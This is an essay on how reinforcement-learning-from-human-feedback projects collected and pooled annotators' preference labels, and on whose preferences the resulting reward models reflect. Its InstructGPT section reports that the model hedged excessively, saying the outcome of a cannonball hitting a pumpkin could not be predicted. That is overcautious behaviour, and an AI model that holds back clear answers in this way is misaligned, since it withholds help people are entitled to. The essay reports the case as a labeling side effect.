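Ziegler and colleagues explained their tasks to Scale AI with written instructions and about 100 example comparisons. The instructions for summarizing Reddit posts were only a few lines long. They defined a good summary as one that was useful and "a good summary in general", stated the important points accurately, and made sense on its own. A summary was bad if it included information that wasn't in the post. These instructions were closer to the short definition that the control group received in the hate speech experiment than to detailed guidelines.

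Scale's hidden tests required freelancers to match its trusted labelers, and Scale only sometimes checked the work against a small number of the researchers' own labels. If the trusted labelers misunderstood what the researchers wanted, freelancers would have to repeat the mistake to pass.

The resulting model mostly copied. Its summaries reproduced whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labelers preferred them to summaries written by people in 96% of comparisons for Reddit posts and 84% for news. The researchers called this worrisome and concluded that the labelers had not evaluated the kind of quality the researchers wanted the model to learn. They evidently had a target of their own and judged the labelers' strong preference to be wrong, although it would have counted as a success if the labels were only meant to measure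 taste.

When the instructions contained a definite rule, the reward signal did reflect it. Labelers for the task of continuing a story in a positive tone were told to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. During one overnight training run, a bug reversed the sign of the reward. The model learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening, because labelers had consistently rated such text lowest.

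### Training labelers to judge like the researchers

Stiennon and colleagues cited this mismatch in explaining why they managed their labelers so closely. They also stated the first two steps of the argument almost outright: their own judgment was the standard, and because they had limited time, "we hire labelers to do the comparisons for us".

Before writing any instructions, the researchers compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements with a small group of labelers. Recruits then went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some comparisons, the researchers immediately showed recruits which summary they had chosen and explained why. Once recruits had passed the threshold for speed and agreement, the team showed them cases on which labelers had disagreed, held office hours, and sometimes discussed individual judgments on video calls.

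The team also worried that labelers' criteria might shift over the months. Most batches therefore included comparisons between summaries from the same two sources, an early model and the people who had written the posts. A change in how often labelers preferred one source would suggest that their criteria had shifted. This check makes sense only if there is a fixed standard that labelers should keep applying.

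The written instructions covered only part of that standard. They listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. They gave no firm rules for trading one quality against another, and labelers were expected to learn how to do this through practice and feedback. Labelers had to infer much of the target from examples of the researchers' choices.

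The procedure worked well enough to expose a problem with its first step. On one subset of the comparisons, labelers matched a researcher's choice 77% of the time, while two researchers matched each other 73% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. Because the researchers disagreed with each other on about a quarter of these comparisons, an annotator who wanted to answer as they would had to choose which researcher to imitate.

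Discussion raised the researchers' agreement from 73% to about 95%. They could have shared a standard all along and applied it carelessly when working alone, perhaps with one missing a false detail that the other noticed. If every comparison had a right answer, this increase would mean that each researcher's accuracy rose from about 84% to about 97%.

Discussion could also have created a new standard. Two colleagues who weigh coverage against accuracy in the wedding dress summaries may settle on an answer because they want to agree. Having two pairs of researchers discuss the same comparisons separately would test this. The pairs should nearly always reach the same verdict if discussion uncovers a shared standard, but often differ if it creates one. The team did not report such a test.

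A target that people settle by discussion is still a target, but it covers only the cases they have discussed and whatever clearly follows from them. In the remaining close calls, labelers were extending a standard that the researchers had not finished setting.

Stiennon and colleagues, who made the clearest use of the extension model, doubted that it would carry over to more contentious tasks. They considered it fairly straightforward to decide what makes a good summary, but wrote that researchers' labels would probably be the wrong gold standard where people might disagree about the correct behavior. In those cases, they wrote, people from the affected groups should help define good behavior and work as labelers. Several members of the team soon went on to build InstructGPT.

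### Whose preferences InstructGPT followed

Ouyang and colleagues discussed whom they had aligned the model to and listed several influences. One was "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and by proxy OpenAI's, since the researchers wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases. The labelers made the choices, and OpenAI's customers wrote most of the prompts, which determined what the model learned to do. Most of those customers had joined through a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees, so they tended to come from the company's own networks. The researchers said they were not claiming that they, the labelers or the customers were the right source of preferences.

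Their hiring test also served more than one purpose. Applicants had to rank responses and identify sensitive texts much as the researchers did. They also wrote replies to sensitive prompts, and the researchers scored those replies out of 7, with a soft cutoff of 6. These three tasks favor people who think like the researchers. Applicants were also asked which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about. Their answers could reveal knowledge the researchers lacked, and Coyne cites the question as a sign of the evidence model in a pipeline otherwise built on extension.

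Designers may want, as part of their own target, to avoid offending groups they know little about, and then they need annotators who know more about them. Coyne allows for this and calls such preferences nested, meaning that the designers want the model to follow some standard other than their own taste.

Nesting is a bigger problem for the argument when it applies to the whole project. InstructGPT's stated aim was to follow the user's intentions, and the researchers asked labelers to infer what each prompt's writer had wanted. The researchers are guessing about that too. If the customer who asked about the necklace wanted a thorough discussion, the researchers chose wrongly and Ruth was right to disagree with them.

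Designers could defend pooling many labelers' guesses on the grounds that each customer wants one thing, so every prompt still has a right answer. This works if the prompt contains enough information to identify what the customer wants. But two customers could send the same question about the necklace, one hoping for an essay and the other for a sentence. The best single score would then depend on how many customers want each, and the labelers' choices estimate that well only if the labelers resemble the customers or can predict their wishes. Of the 19 labelers who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. This mix matters a good deal if the labelers' own taste is used as a substitute for the customers', but not if they are applying the researchers' taste.

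The project also provides some of the best evidence that instructions can set a target. While collecting training data, the researchers asked labelers to prioritize helpfulness. For the final evaluations, they asked them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness, "since this is what we really care about". In both cases, they expected labelers to rank by the priority in the instructions.

The training labels deliberately departed from the designers' real priorities. The team prioritized helpfulness because teaching a model to refuse requests involved difficult design decisions, which it left for later. The reward model therefore generalized from labels that followed a provisional instruction.

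Sometimes an instruction had more effect than the researchers wanted. They had told labelers to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and suspected this was partly why the model hedged so much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball into a pumpkin at high speed, the model said there were too many unpredictable factors to know, even though the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. If every labeler takes the same instruction too far, they all make similar errors, and pooling their judgments passes those errors on to the model.

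### What the instructions leave to taste

Critics can object that the designers never specified their target well enough for annotators to apply it. For InstructGPT's final evaluations, labelers had instructions to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne argues that annotators could not tell whether to apply company policy, their own understanding of these words or their community's. Different annotators would choose differently, and Coyne suggests that this confusion may partly explain the low agreement rates in RLHF.

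The instructions contained more than those three words. They included notes that "football" shouldn't automatically mean American football and that the model should refute a question's false premise. When the criteria conflicted, truthfulness and harmlessness usually came first, but labelers should choose the more helpful output if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the stakes were low. All 19 labelers who answered the survey agreed that the instructions made their task clear, 11 of them strongly, though Ruth and Tomas could both find the instructions clear and still understand them differently.

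A more serious problem is that when the rules didn't settle a borderline case, the instructions told labelers to ask "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant" trying to help with the task. This question is close to the descriptive group's in the hate speech experiment. Ruth would rather receive the long answer, so she is following her instructions when she chooses it.

Designers can reply that all guidelines have gaps. Röttger and colleagues accept this, noting that even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. A team can narrow the gaps as it finds them. Ouyang and colleagues stopped asking whether an output was "potentially harmful" because the question required too much speculation about how somebody would use the output. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the output denigrated a protected class. A company whose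 policy has gaps also still has a policy, which new employees follow where it applies and supplement with their own judgment where it doesn't.

This reply preserves the target, but the argument then justifies pooling only for comparisons that the designers' standard decides. If the designers have no view about a comparison, or have told labelers to follow their own views, no choice is an error and the third step doesn't apply. Pooling then averages labelers' tastes that the designers never prescribed.

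Nobody has measured how much written guidelines can reduce the usual 27% disagreement in RLHF comparisons. In the hate speech experiment, detailed guidelines removed about three quarters of the disagreement. A similar experiment on RLHF comparisons would measure this by having one group report its own preferences, another use a short definition and a third use full guidelines. Ouyang and colleagues called for more study of how different instructions affect the labels and the model.

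### Hiring for agreement

Selecting annotators who agree with the researchers can make a standard look more widely shared than it is. Suppose the researchers like short answers and Tomas matches them on 85% of the comparisons in a hiring test. Ruth does equally well except where length decides the answer, and there she matches them only 15% of the time. If length decides a fraction $f$ of the test, her overall rate is:

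$$0.85(1-f)+0.15f=0.85-0.7f$$

Ruth scores 71% and misses a 75% cutoff if length decides a fifth of the comparisons, but she scores 78% and passes if it decides a tenth. So the test removes people whose differences affect many comparisons and admits people who differ strongly on something that comes up less often. Agreement will tend to be higher among the people who pass than among all applicants, but the narrower differences remain in the data. InstructGPT's unscreened labelers agreed with each other more than the screened ones did, so screening may have had little effect on overall agreement in that case.

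Under the extension model, none of this is a fault. The team is looking for people who judge as the researchers would, not surveying applicants' tastes, so someone who judges differently would do the job badly. Coyne even calls concerns about representation "simply misplaced" if the aim is only to reproduce what the designers would have said.

Selection becomes a problem when a team treats the resulting agreement as a finding about people in general, or presents the labels as the public's independent judgment. Coyne calls this misattribution and warns that it can appear to shift responsibility for a model's behavior from the designers to the annotators. Ouyang and colleagues avoided this by describing their model as aligned to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and themselves, rather than to human values.

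### One target does not require anonymous labels

Even if the first three steps are sound, the fourth does not follow. They show that the team should produce one score, but not that it should ignore who gave each label in doing so.

If the researchers' judgment is the standard, some annotators match it more often than others. Suppose one annotator matches it 85% of the time and another 65%, with independent errors. When they vote on the same comparison, the best weight for each vote is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that the annotator is right. The weights are about 1.73 and 0.62, so the better annotator's vote should count for nearly three times as much, and weighting the two equally would make the combined label less accurate.

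Consistent departures from the standard are a bigger problem. Let $d^*$ be the difference between two responses' scores by the researchers' standard, and let $d^*+b_h$ be the difference by annotator $h$'s own standard. If the departures $b_h$ are small, a pooled model learns approximately

$$d^*+\bar b,$$

where $\bar b$ is the average departure among the people who gave the labels. This equals the target only if the departures cancel. In the 2019 summarization project they did not, because enough labelers favored copied sentences to pull the whole reward model in that direction.

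If the researchers know who gave each label, they can judge a sample of each annotator's comparisons, estimate that person's $b_h$, and subtract it. Ruth's labels would then still be useful on accuracy and clarity, but her fondness for length would not affect the score. So even a team with a single target and no interest in serving its annotators' different tastes has a reason to keep track of who gave each label.

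Stiennon and colleagues gained nothing by dropping low-agreement workers, so correcting for a known habit may also have brought little benefit. Unlike dropping workers, though, correction would have kept everything else those workers judged well.

### Anthropic's open definitions

The argument cannot explain why Anthropic pooled its labels, because the team there did not start with the kind of target the argument requires. Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit", and did not filter workers by agreement. Instead, they checked samples of workers' writing, conjecturing that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also be better judges of its replies.

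The team considered the usual method, in which researchers label some examples carefully and then check workers against those labels and against each other, but it was hard to adapt to open-ended conversations. They also tried having crowdworkers review one another's conversations. As conversations became more sophisticated, choosing between replies got harder, so people who often raised difficult topics received lower agreement scores. Filtering by agreement would have penalized some of the most ambitious contributors.

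The team gave crowdworkers some guidance on the definitions. It told them that "lying isn't helpful", and its longer instructions explained that someone who asks for something practical may just want a concise response. Ruth might choose the short answer after reading that. Researchers also discussed difficult cases with their regular workers on Slack, which Coyne thinks weakened the independent judgment the team relied on. Still, researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only 63% of the comparisons they both judged, so whatever guidance the workers received did not bring them very close to the researchers' view.

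Anthropic's hope of benefiting from the wisdom of the crowd suggests a different principled defense of combining people's judgments, one that doesn't need a target set by the designers. If 11 people judge independently and each picks the better reply 65% of the time, a majority of them will be right about 85% of the time. This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem, which requires that one reply really is better and that people recognize it more often than not. That is plausible when one reply contains a factual error, but for the necklace, there may be nothing to be right about except what people prefer.

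Coyne recommends keeping the proportions in evidence about preferences rather than reducing them to a winner. A pooled reward model partly does this, since a response that 84% of people choose scores further above the alternative than one that 55% choose. But those proportions have little influence once training pushes the policy toward the highest-scoring answer.

Bai and colleagues also said that they mainly wanted to find out whether their training techniques worked. It hardly matters for that purpose whose idea of helpfulness the model learns, but the aim doesn't favor pooling annotators' preferences over using a reward model that distinguishes between them.

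### From guidelines to constitutions

The single-target design persists even when a language model replaces the human annotators. In AI feedback, the model compares the responses and picks one. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, it chooses by applying a list of written principles. Coyne, writing in 2026, describes AI feedback as a major new trend that is much cheaper than human labeling and performs about as well or better on benchmarks.

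Companies have also written longer descriptions of how they want their models to behave. OpenAI revised its Model Spec several times in 2025, and Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. These documents serve the same purpose as InstructGPT's labeling guidelines, but they are public. Röttger and colleagues consider this visibility an advantage of prescriptive annotation, because people can examine and dispute a belief once it is written down. Outsiders could not do that with answers the researchers gave in a private chat room.

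AI feedback fits the four-step argument better than any group of annotators did. The designers write down their target and one model applies it to every comparison, which leaves no differences between annotators to pool. Coyne points out that constitutional principles also tend to be more specific than an instruction to avoid harm, so they express more of the designers' own preferences.

Written principles still leave gaps that the model has to fill. In Coyne's account, whether a model applies a principle depends on the meanings and intuitions it absorbed from its training text. These may reflect careful moral thinking, a community's standards or a mixture. Many people's judgments therefore still merge into one, but they do so before anyone collects a comparison, in text that rarely shows who held which view.

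This can make disagreement harder to notice. Suppose the principle is to choose the more helpful answer to the necklace question, and the model picks the short one every time. The labels look consistent, even though the principle doesn't specify whether short answers are better. With human annotators, an occasional vote from Ruth would at least have shown that the question was open.

Some variants change who sets the target. In Collective Constitutional AI, a group chosen to represent the public writes the principles instead of the designers, which Coyne reads as a mixture of authority and evidence. The group still has to settle its disagreements while writing a single constitution. Inverse Constitutional AI uses a language model to extract principles from annotators' existing choices. If the labels are pooled, a principle favoring brevity could emerge simply because people like Tomas outnumber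 people like Ruth. Extracting Ruth's principles separately would require knowing which labels were hers.

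## The record of which annotator gave which label

Separating Ruth's principles from Tomas's requires knowing which labels were hers. One simple explanation for pooling is that there was no per-annotator data. That could mean that nobody recorded who gave each label, that a vendor kept the record to itself, or that a team had the record but didn't publish it or didn't use it to train the reward model. Only the first would have made per-annotator models impossible for everyone.

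### Buying labels from a vendor

Ziegler and colleagues had the least information of the language teams, because Scale AI returned only the number of the chosen response. Scale used hidden test questions to estimate each freelancer's reliability and adjust how often it tested them, but it did not show customers these details.

For 5% of the queries, five different labelers each gave an answer. The team could count how often the five answers matched without knowing who gave them. To find out whether the same labeler usually disagreed with the others, the team would have needed a code for each labeler that stayed the same across queries, which the paper doesn't describe.

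Such a code would have been useful even to a team that saw all disagreement as error. By the time Scale identified a poor worker, the reward model might already have learned from some of that person's labels. During a run with continuous data collection, the team retrained the reward model from scratch 19 times on all the labels collected so far. With a code on each label, they could have dropped the poor worker's labels the next time they retrained it.

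In an earlier version of the task, labelers rated responses from 1 to 10. Two good labelers would often rank responses in much the same order but use different parts of the scale, so someone had to normalize the ratings, which required knowing which ones came from the same person. Choosing the best response avoids this problem, because a generous and a harsh labeler with the same ranking make the same choice. Changing the format therefore removed one reason to keep track of labelers, but Ruth and Tomas would still have chosen different necklace answers.

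### Teams that knew their annotators

A year later, Stiennon and colleagues found labelers through the freelancing site Upwork and two vendors, including Scale. This time the labelers worked on OpenAI's own website, where each had a profile, and the team could collect all their answers in one database. A team could therefore hire through a vendor and still record who gave each label.

The team used these records throughout the project to assign comparisons, check agreement on the shared questions, and set each labeler's confidence threshold for matching the researchers.

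The team used these confidence thresholds to choose a reward model. They trained between 3 and 10 versions from different random starting points and kept the one that best predicted held-out labels, counting only labels above each annotator's threshold. These were the labels most likely to match the team's own judgments. Annotators' identities therefore affected which version the team kept, but the loss used to train each version ignored who had given the labels.

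Ouyang and colleagues must also have known who gave each label for InstructGPT, since they divided their labelers into groups to test their reward models.

Bai and colleagues could also tell their crowdworkers apart, since they reviewed the most prolific ones and banned a few others for very poor work. They probably had more labels per person than any of the OpenAI teams. If about 20 people supplied 80% of just the first 86,000 comparisons, they averaged about 3,400 choices each.

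"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", the 2017 paper on simulated robots and Atari games, lists only clips and choices in its training records, so it is unclear whether the researchers kept contractors' identities elsewhere.

### What the public releases contain

OpenAI published 64,832 of Stiennon and colleagues' summary comparisons, each with a "worker" field containing a code for the person who made the choice. In the documentation's example, a worker picks the second of two summaries with a confidence of 8. That record also includes the worker's notes on what each summary seemed to mean before they read the post. Anyone can group the comparisons by worker code and fit the loss with an annotator index.

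The release also includes repeated labels, where more than one person judged the same comparison. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) uses these comparisons. In one, 22 votes split 11 to 11 between two summaries of a question about whether to revisit childhood places on a road trip. In another, all 22 votes went to the same summary of a post about dating a married man.

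They trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons, chosen for high agreement, for low agreement, for the usual mix, and at random. The usual mix produced the most accurate model and the low-agreement set the least accurate. At the same point in training, the high-agreement model's scores tracked experts' ratings of factual consistency much better than the mixed model's did (rank correlations of 0.72 and 0.22), but tracked ratings of coherence less well (0.29 and 0.53).

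Gooding and Mansoor argue that agreement depends heavily on how much two summaries differ in quality. They counted votes but didn't track individual voters. Someone could use the worker codes to check whether the 11 people who chose the first road trip summary also agree with each other on other comparisons. If they do, they probably share a taste, but if they split at random, the two summaries were probably just close in quality.

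The public data from Bai and colleagues at Anthropic does not allow this check, because each preference record contains a chosen and a rejected version of a conversation but no code identifying the crowdworker. The InstructGPT comparisons are not public.

Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, released a dataset made by more than 13,500 volunteers, who wrote messages as both the user and the assistant and ranked each other's replies. The website awarded points for completed tasks, so it must have recorded who did each one. But a copy of the data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, has a code for the author of every message and none for the people who ranked the replies.

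Before release, the OpenAssistant team merged the volunteers' rankings with a variant of Tideman's method. The standard method compares replies in pairs, accepts the strongest majorities first and skips any that contradict those it has already accepted. One prompt in the data, about the economic term "monopsony", has three replies, ranked 0, 1 and 2. Each reply also has an average quality rating. If two volunteers had preferred a short reply and a third had preferred a long one, the short reply would rank higher, and the ranks would not show that anyone had disagreed.

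| Project | Who knew which annotator gave each label | Annotator codes in public data | Known use of identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Scale AI | no | Scale tested and removed freelancers |
| Stiennon and colleagues | the team | yes | assigning work, feedback, choosing a reward model |
| Ouyang and colleagues | the team | comparisons not public | testing on a held-out group of labelers |
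| Bai and colleagues | the team | no | choosing whom to keep working with |
| Kilcher and colleagues | the team | for authors, not rankers | awarding points |

In describing their data collection, the teams do not give privacy or contracts as a reason for leaving out identities. Privacy could plausibly explain leaving them out of published data, because a long series of choices and written notes can reveal a lot about a person even when a code replaces their name. But it would not explain why a team ignored identities in its own training, and OpenAI did publish coded identities in at least one case. The nearest thing to a stated privacy measure is that Stiennon and colleagues surveyed their labelers' age, nationality and education anonymously, so they could not connect those characteristics to anyone's labels.

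### Methods for using the records

Researchers had been modeling individual raters for decades. As Raj notes, the statistician Georg Rasch published a model in 1960 with parameters for individuals. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method estimates how often each person makes mistakes, even when nobody knows the right answers. It assumes that each item has one right answer and that people make mistakes independently.

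A simplified version with two options shows how this is possible. Suppose annotator $i$ picks the right response with probability $p_i$, and annotators $i$ and $j$ agree on a share $a_{ij}$ of their comparisons. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which gives:

$$2a_{ij}-1=(2p_i-1)(2p_j-1)$$

With three annotators, there are three agreement rates and three unknown accuracies. If each does better than guessing, the first annotator's accuracy follows from:

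$$(2p_1-1)^2=\frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}$$

If the agreement rates are 74%, 66% and 62%, the right side is $0.48\times 0.32/0.24=0.64$, so $p_1=0.9$. The same calculation gives 0.8 and 0.7 for the other two. Dawid and Skene's full method handles more categories. It alternates between estimating the right answers, with more weight given to reliable people, and estimating each person's reliability from those answers.

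The method needs a code for each annotator and items that several people have labeled. It would suit a team that wants one standard, but it treats every consistent difference between annotators as an error. If most annotators prefer short answers, it would rate an annotator who prefers long ones as inaccurate whenever length decides the choice.

Davani and colleagues published a method in 2022 that learns from annotators who disagree without deciding who is right. As Gooding and Mansoor describe it, a network learns one shared representation of the text and treats predicting each annotator's labels as a separate task. In a reward model, each annotator would have their own final layer. That layer has about 4,100 weights in Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter model, so separate layers for forty annotators would add only about 160,000 weights. The method needs a code identifying who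 gave each label and plenty of labels from each person, but the annotators don't all have to label the same items.

Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses each annotator's past labels and characteristics, such as age or political views, to predict how that annotator would label a new item. The user then chooses the makeup of a jury, and the system combines the predictions for annotators who fit it. This requires linking each label to the characteristics of the annotator who gave it, which an anonymous survey cannot do.

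The 2022 methods came too late for the first three RLHF projects and at about the same time as InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant. But even without those methods, a team in 2020 could have estimated each labeler's accuracy, or added a few terms to the reward model for each labeler's preference about length or detail.

### Forty people or fifteen hundred

InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors would probably have provided barely enough data to estimate error rates with Dawid and Skene's method. If each contractor ranked about 825 prompts and 10% came from a shared pool, as in the 2020 project, there would be about 82 shared rankings per person. If the team counted one choice from each ranking and knew the right answers, an estimated accuracy of 80% would have a margin of error of about nine points either way. That would be precise enough to identify someone who was guessing, but not to distinguish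 a good annotator from a slightly better one.

Preferences are easier to estimate, because every comparison between answers of different lengths gives some information about how much Ruth likes length. If the answers differed only in length in 800 of her comparisons, the share in which she chose the longer one would have a margin of error of about 3.5 points. The team could easily tell someone who chose the longer answer 60% of the time from someone who chose it 50% of the time. Real answers differ in many ways at once, so the estimate would be less precise, and fitting a separate 4,100-weight layer for her would still rely heavily on everyone else's data.

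Whether the record can be used to tell annotators' preferences apart also depends on which comparisons each person judged. OpenAI's team could use its website to assign similar material to everyone. Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote their own prompts, so if one mostly asked for gift ideas and another for computer code, their choices could differ because of the topic.

Forty people are too few, however, to show how users in general differ. If 5% of users share some taste, a random group of 40 would include two of them on average, but has a 13% chance of including none. The contractors were also not a random group, since OpenAI had selected them partly for agreeing with its researchers.

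PRISM, the 2024 dataset of ratings on a 100-point scale that Ghafouri and colleagues used to study inconsistency, can show much more of the variety among people than InstructGPT's data could, but much less about any one person. It covers 1,500 people from 75 countries, and each has a code that stays the same across their conversations. But Raj could extract only 26,876 preference pairs from 1,391 of them, or about 19 each. With 19 comparisons, the margin of error for a person's preference about length would be about 22 percentage points.

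Some newer datasets collect several judgments of each item instead. *Hidden Consensus* had 20 Malaysian participants judge answers to 107 prompts. Three people judged each prompt, marking each of its three answers as acceptable or not. On 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two answers. The paper treats this as evidence that picking a single winner hides other valid answers.

But participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with a majority. The result shows that people will accept several answers when nobody makes them choose, but not that they do so because of stable cultural views. Testing that would require following each person across prompts, and each participant judged only about 16.

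### How much the rater's identity helps

Raj's method, PEBS, which fits a slope and an offset for each rater on top of one shared score, is a direct test of what PRISM's annotator codes add to a pooled reward model. Because a line fitted to a few ratings is unreliable, the method pulls each person's line toward the average. For the slope, the weight on person $h$'s own estimate is:

$$\omega_h=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V_h}$$

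Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of slopes between people and $V_h$ is the uncertainty in the estimate of this person's slope. If the two are equal, the method uses a slope halfway between the person's own and the average. The method adjusts the offset the same way.

Raj tested the method on held-out ratings from 1,394 people. The error below is the root mean squared error, a typical distance between predicted and actual ratings that gives large misses more weight.

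| Prediction method | Error on the 100-point scale | Compared with one line for everybody |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model without a fitted line | 27.13 | 6.3% worse |
| One line for everybody | 25.52 | |
| A separate line for each person | 23.73 | 7.0% better |
| Separate lines pulled toward the average | 23.33 | 8.6% better |

Using annotators' identities therefore reduced the error by about 2.2 points out of 100. When Raj used each person's earlier ratings to predict their later ones, the gain was 7.6%, so the differences between annotators lasted at least for the length of the study. On PluriHarms, the dataset of harm ratings, the gain was 9.7%.

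Most of the improvement came from learning how generous each person's ratings were. Personal offsets alone reduced the error by 7.5%, and personal slopes alone by 0.7%. Offsets and positive slopes don't change the order of two responses, and only one person's slope was negative, so the method could hardly get better at predicting which response people preferred. It was right 68.34% of the time, the same as the single line.

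The corrected scores improved the Bradley-Terry loss on held-out pairs by 5.7%, because slopes affect how decisive a predicted choice is. But the typical pair hardly changed, and most of the gain came from a minority of people. Raj links the gain to unusual offsets on hard pairs, but offsets cancel here too, so the slopes must be responsible.

Other cases show little or no benefit:

- On MultiPref, whose annotators choose between responses instead of rating them on a long scale, the gain was 0.5%. Raj's formula for forecasting gains had predicted 18%.
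- On a later OpenAssistant release, the gain was 1.2%. Raj grouped ratings by who had written each message, and the public data from the project does not identify the rankers.
- With three ratings per person, the corrected predictions were worse than using one line for everybody. They became better at five, while completely separate lines needed 20 to break even.
- The correction helped 72% of people and hurt 28%. It pulls people with few ratings most strongly toward the average, so a person with unusual views and few ratings could lose out.

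The effects were much larger on HelpSteer2, ranging from a 42% reduction in error with one base model to an error 2.7 times as large with another. Raj grouped those ratings by prompt, so they provide little evidence about differences between annotators.

In another experiment, Raj used the corrected scores to relabel preference pairs and trained new models on them with DPO. Accuracy on people absent from training rose 8.8 points with one model and 12.9 with another. The models had no ratings from these people, so the gain presumably came from better training labels rather than from fitting individual tastes.

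Raj's results suggest that replacing individual codes with demographic groups to protect privacy would lose nearly all the information about people's offsets. Of six characteristics, including age, region and political orientation, only gender was reliably related to the offsets, and it explained less than 2% of the variation.

These results measure the effect of one simple correction, not how much a reward model would gain from letting each person weigh length, detail or warmth differently, as in Barreto and colleagues' design. Raj cites a 2026 benchmark of individual users' preferences on which the best reward models reached 75.9%, which leaves room for improvement.

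### When the responses are too alike

Even complete records cannot show preferences that annotators had no chance to express. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If every reply on offer is secular, the difference between these groups may never appear in the data.

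The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 language models. They then sampled sets of four answers from each model, generating each answer independently, as is usual. On average, only 15% of the sets contained an answer that leaned toward traditional values. When the researchers instead asked a model to write four answers reflecting diverse values, the share rose to 60%. A language model classified the answers, and it had matched the researchers' own labels 80–91% of the time.

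PRISM has the same weakness, although its responses came from 21 models. Standard training methods struggled to learn preferences for traditional or secular values from those responses, and did much better with sets of responses that a single model had generated to be diverse. InstructGPT's contractors ranked several samples from a model for each prompt, so the 800 rankings from each contractor may also contain less information about that person's values than one would expect from so many.

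Zhang, Milli and colleagues used these more varied responses to collect 233,319 comparisons for their dataset, Community Alignment. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of responses, so researchers can see where people disagreed. Annotators also took part in many conversations, so researchers can check whether the same people keep disagreeing in the same way. Annotators explained 44% of their choices. Such an explanation could show whether Ruth chose the long necklace answer for its length or for something only that answer mentioned.

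## Whether one assistant needs one reward

Even a team that knew exactly what Ruth and Tomas each prefer would have to decide what its assistant tells a stranger who asks about the necklace. This suggests an argument for pooling that does not depend on budgets or missing records. The argument is that a company ships one model, which needs one default behavior, so training needs one reward.

Much of this is right. A model with no information about its readers has to treat Ruth and Tomas alike. Shirali and colleagues add that a company may want one policy for everyone even when it could personalize, for example when a widely accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. Some people will then get answers they like less. Ouyang and colleagues accepted this, writing that no one can train a system "aligned to everyone's preferences at once".

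The last step does not follow, however. PPO needs a single number when it trains the policy, and by then the team has already fitted its reward model. The team could fit separate scores for Ruth and Tomas first and combine them afterwards:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_h w_h\,r_h(x,y)$$

Here $r_h$ is person $h$'s score and $w_h$ is the weight the team gives that person. PPO still gets one reward and the company still ships one model, but someone has to choose the weights and can be asked to defend them.

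A team that pools its labels also combines its annotators' preferences, without having to say how. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) survey this problem in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn individual preferences into collective decisions. They point out that a routine step in preparing data can change the voting rule used to combine preferences. If the team keeps every label, the pooled loss ranks responses by Borda count. If it first reduces each comparison to a majority vote, the result is the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat by a majority.

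Copeland and Borda can pick different winners from the same annotators. In Shirali and colleagues' example, response Y narrowly beats both X and Z, so it wins under Copeland. X beats Z by much more than Y does, so X wins under Borda if the team samples all three equally often. In this case, an engineer who cleans up the data by majority vote changes which answer the assistant learns to prefer.

Training the policy can then magnify a narrow win. Halpern and colleagues give the policy that best balances reward against staying close to the starting model:

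$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

A larger $\beta$ gives the reward more weight. If one response scores 0.1 higher than another, training multiplies its odds relative to the other by about 1.1 when $\beta=1$ and by about 7.4 when $\beta=20$.

### One user on purpose

Before InstructGPT, alignment researchers had described the problem in terms of a single user. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) asked how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions". In their scheme, all the feedback comes from the person the agent is meant to serve, so pooling it into one reward is harmless.

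The paper deliberately leaves out other users. A disclaimer in its introduction lists questions it does not consider, including whose preferences an agent should follow and how to trade off different users' preferences. It calls these questions obviously important but limits its scope to "aligning a single agent to a single user".

They also claimed that their approach would work whatever the answers were, given enough feedback. This is true of reward models generally, since a network can learn an average or weighted score as easily as one person's. But the answers affect what kind of feedback a team must collect, as well as how much. For example, a team that wants to give some people more weight has to know which labels came from them.

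Jan Leike later co-led the InstructGPT team at OpenAI, and Ouyang and colleagues cite the 2018 paper when they state their aim of following the user's intentions. By then the model had many users, OpenAI's customers, and the labels came from about 40 people outside that group. The team discussed at length whom it was aligning the model to, but kept a loss that suits a single user.

### How well the pooled reward served other people

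Ouyang and colleagues had some evidence that one reward was good enough. They hired a second group of labelers who produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training labelers did. In the main evaluation, labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model in 85% of comparisons with GPT-3. That fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions.

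The test with five groups of labelers supports the same conclusion. The reward models' accuracy fell from 72.4% on the labelers who trained them to 69.6% on the fifth group. That drop is larger than the margins of error (0.4 and 0.9 points), so the models had learned something specific to the labelers who trained them, but they kept seven eighths of their advantage over guessing.

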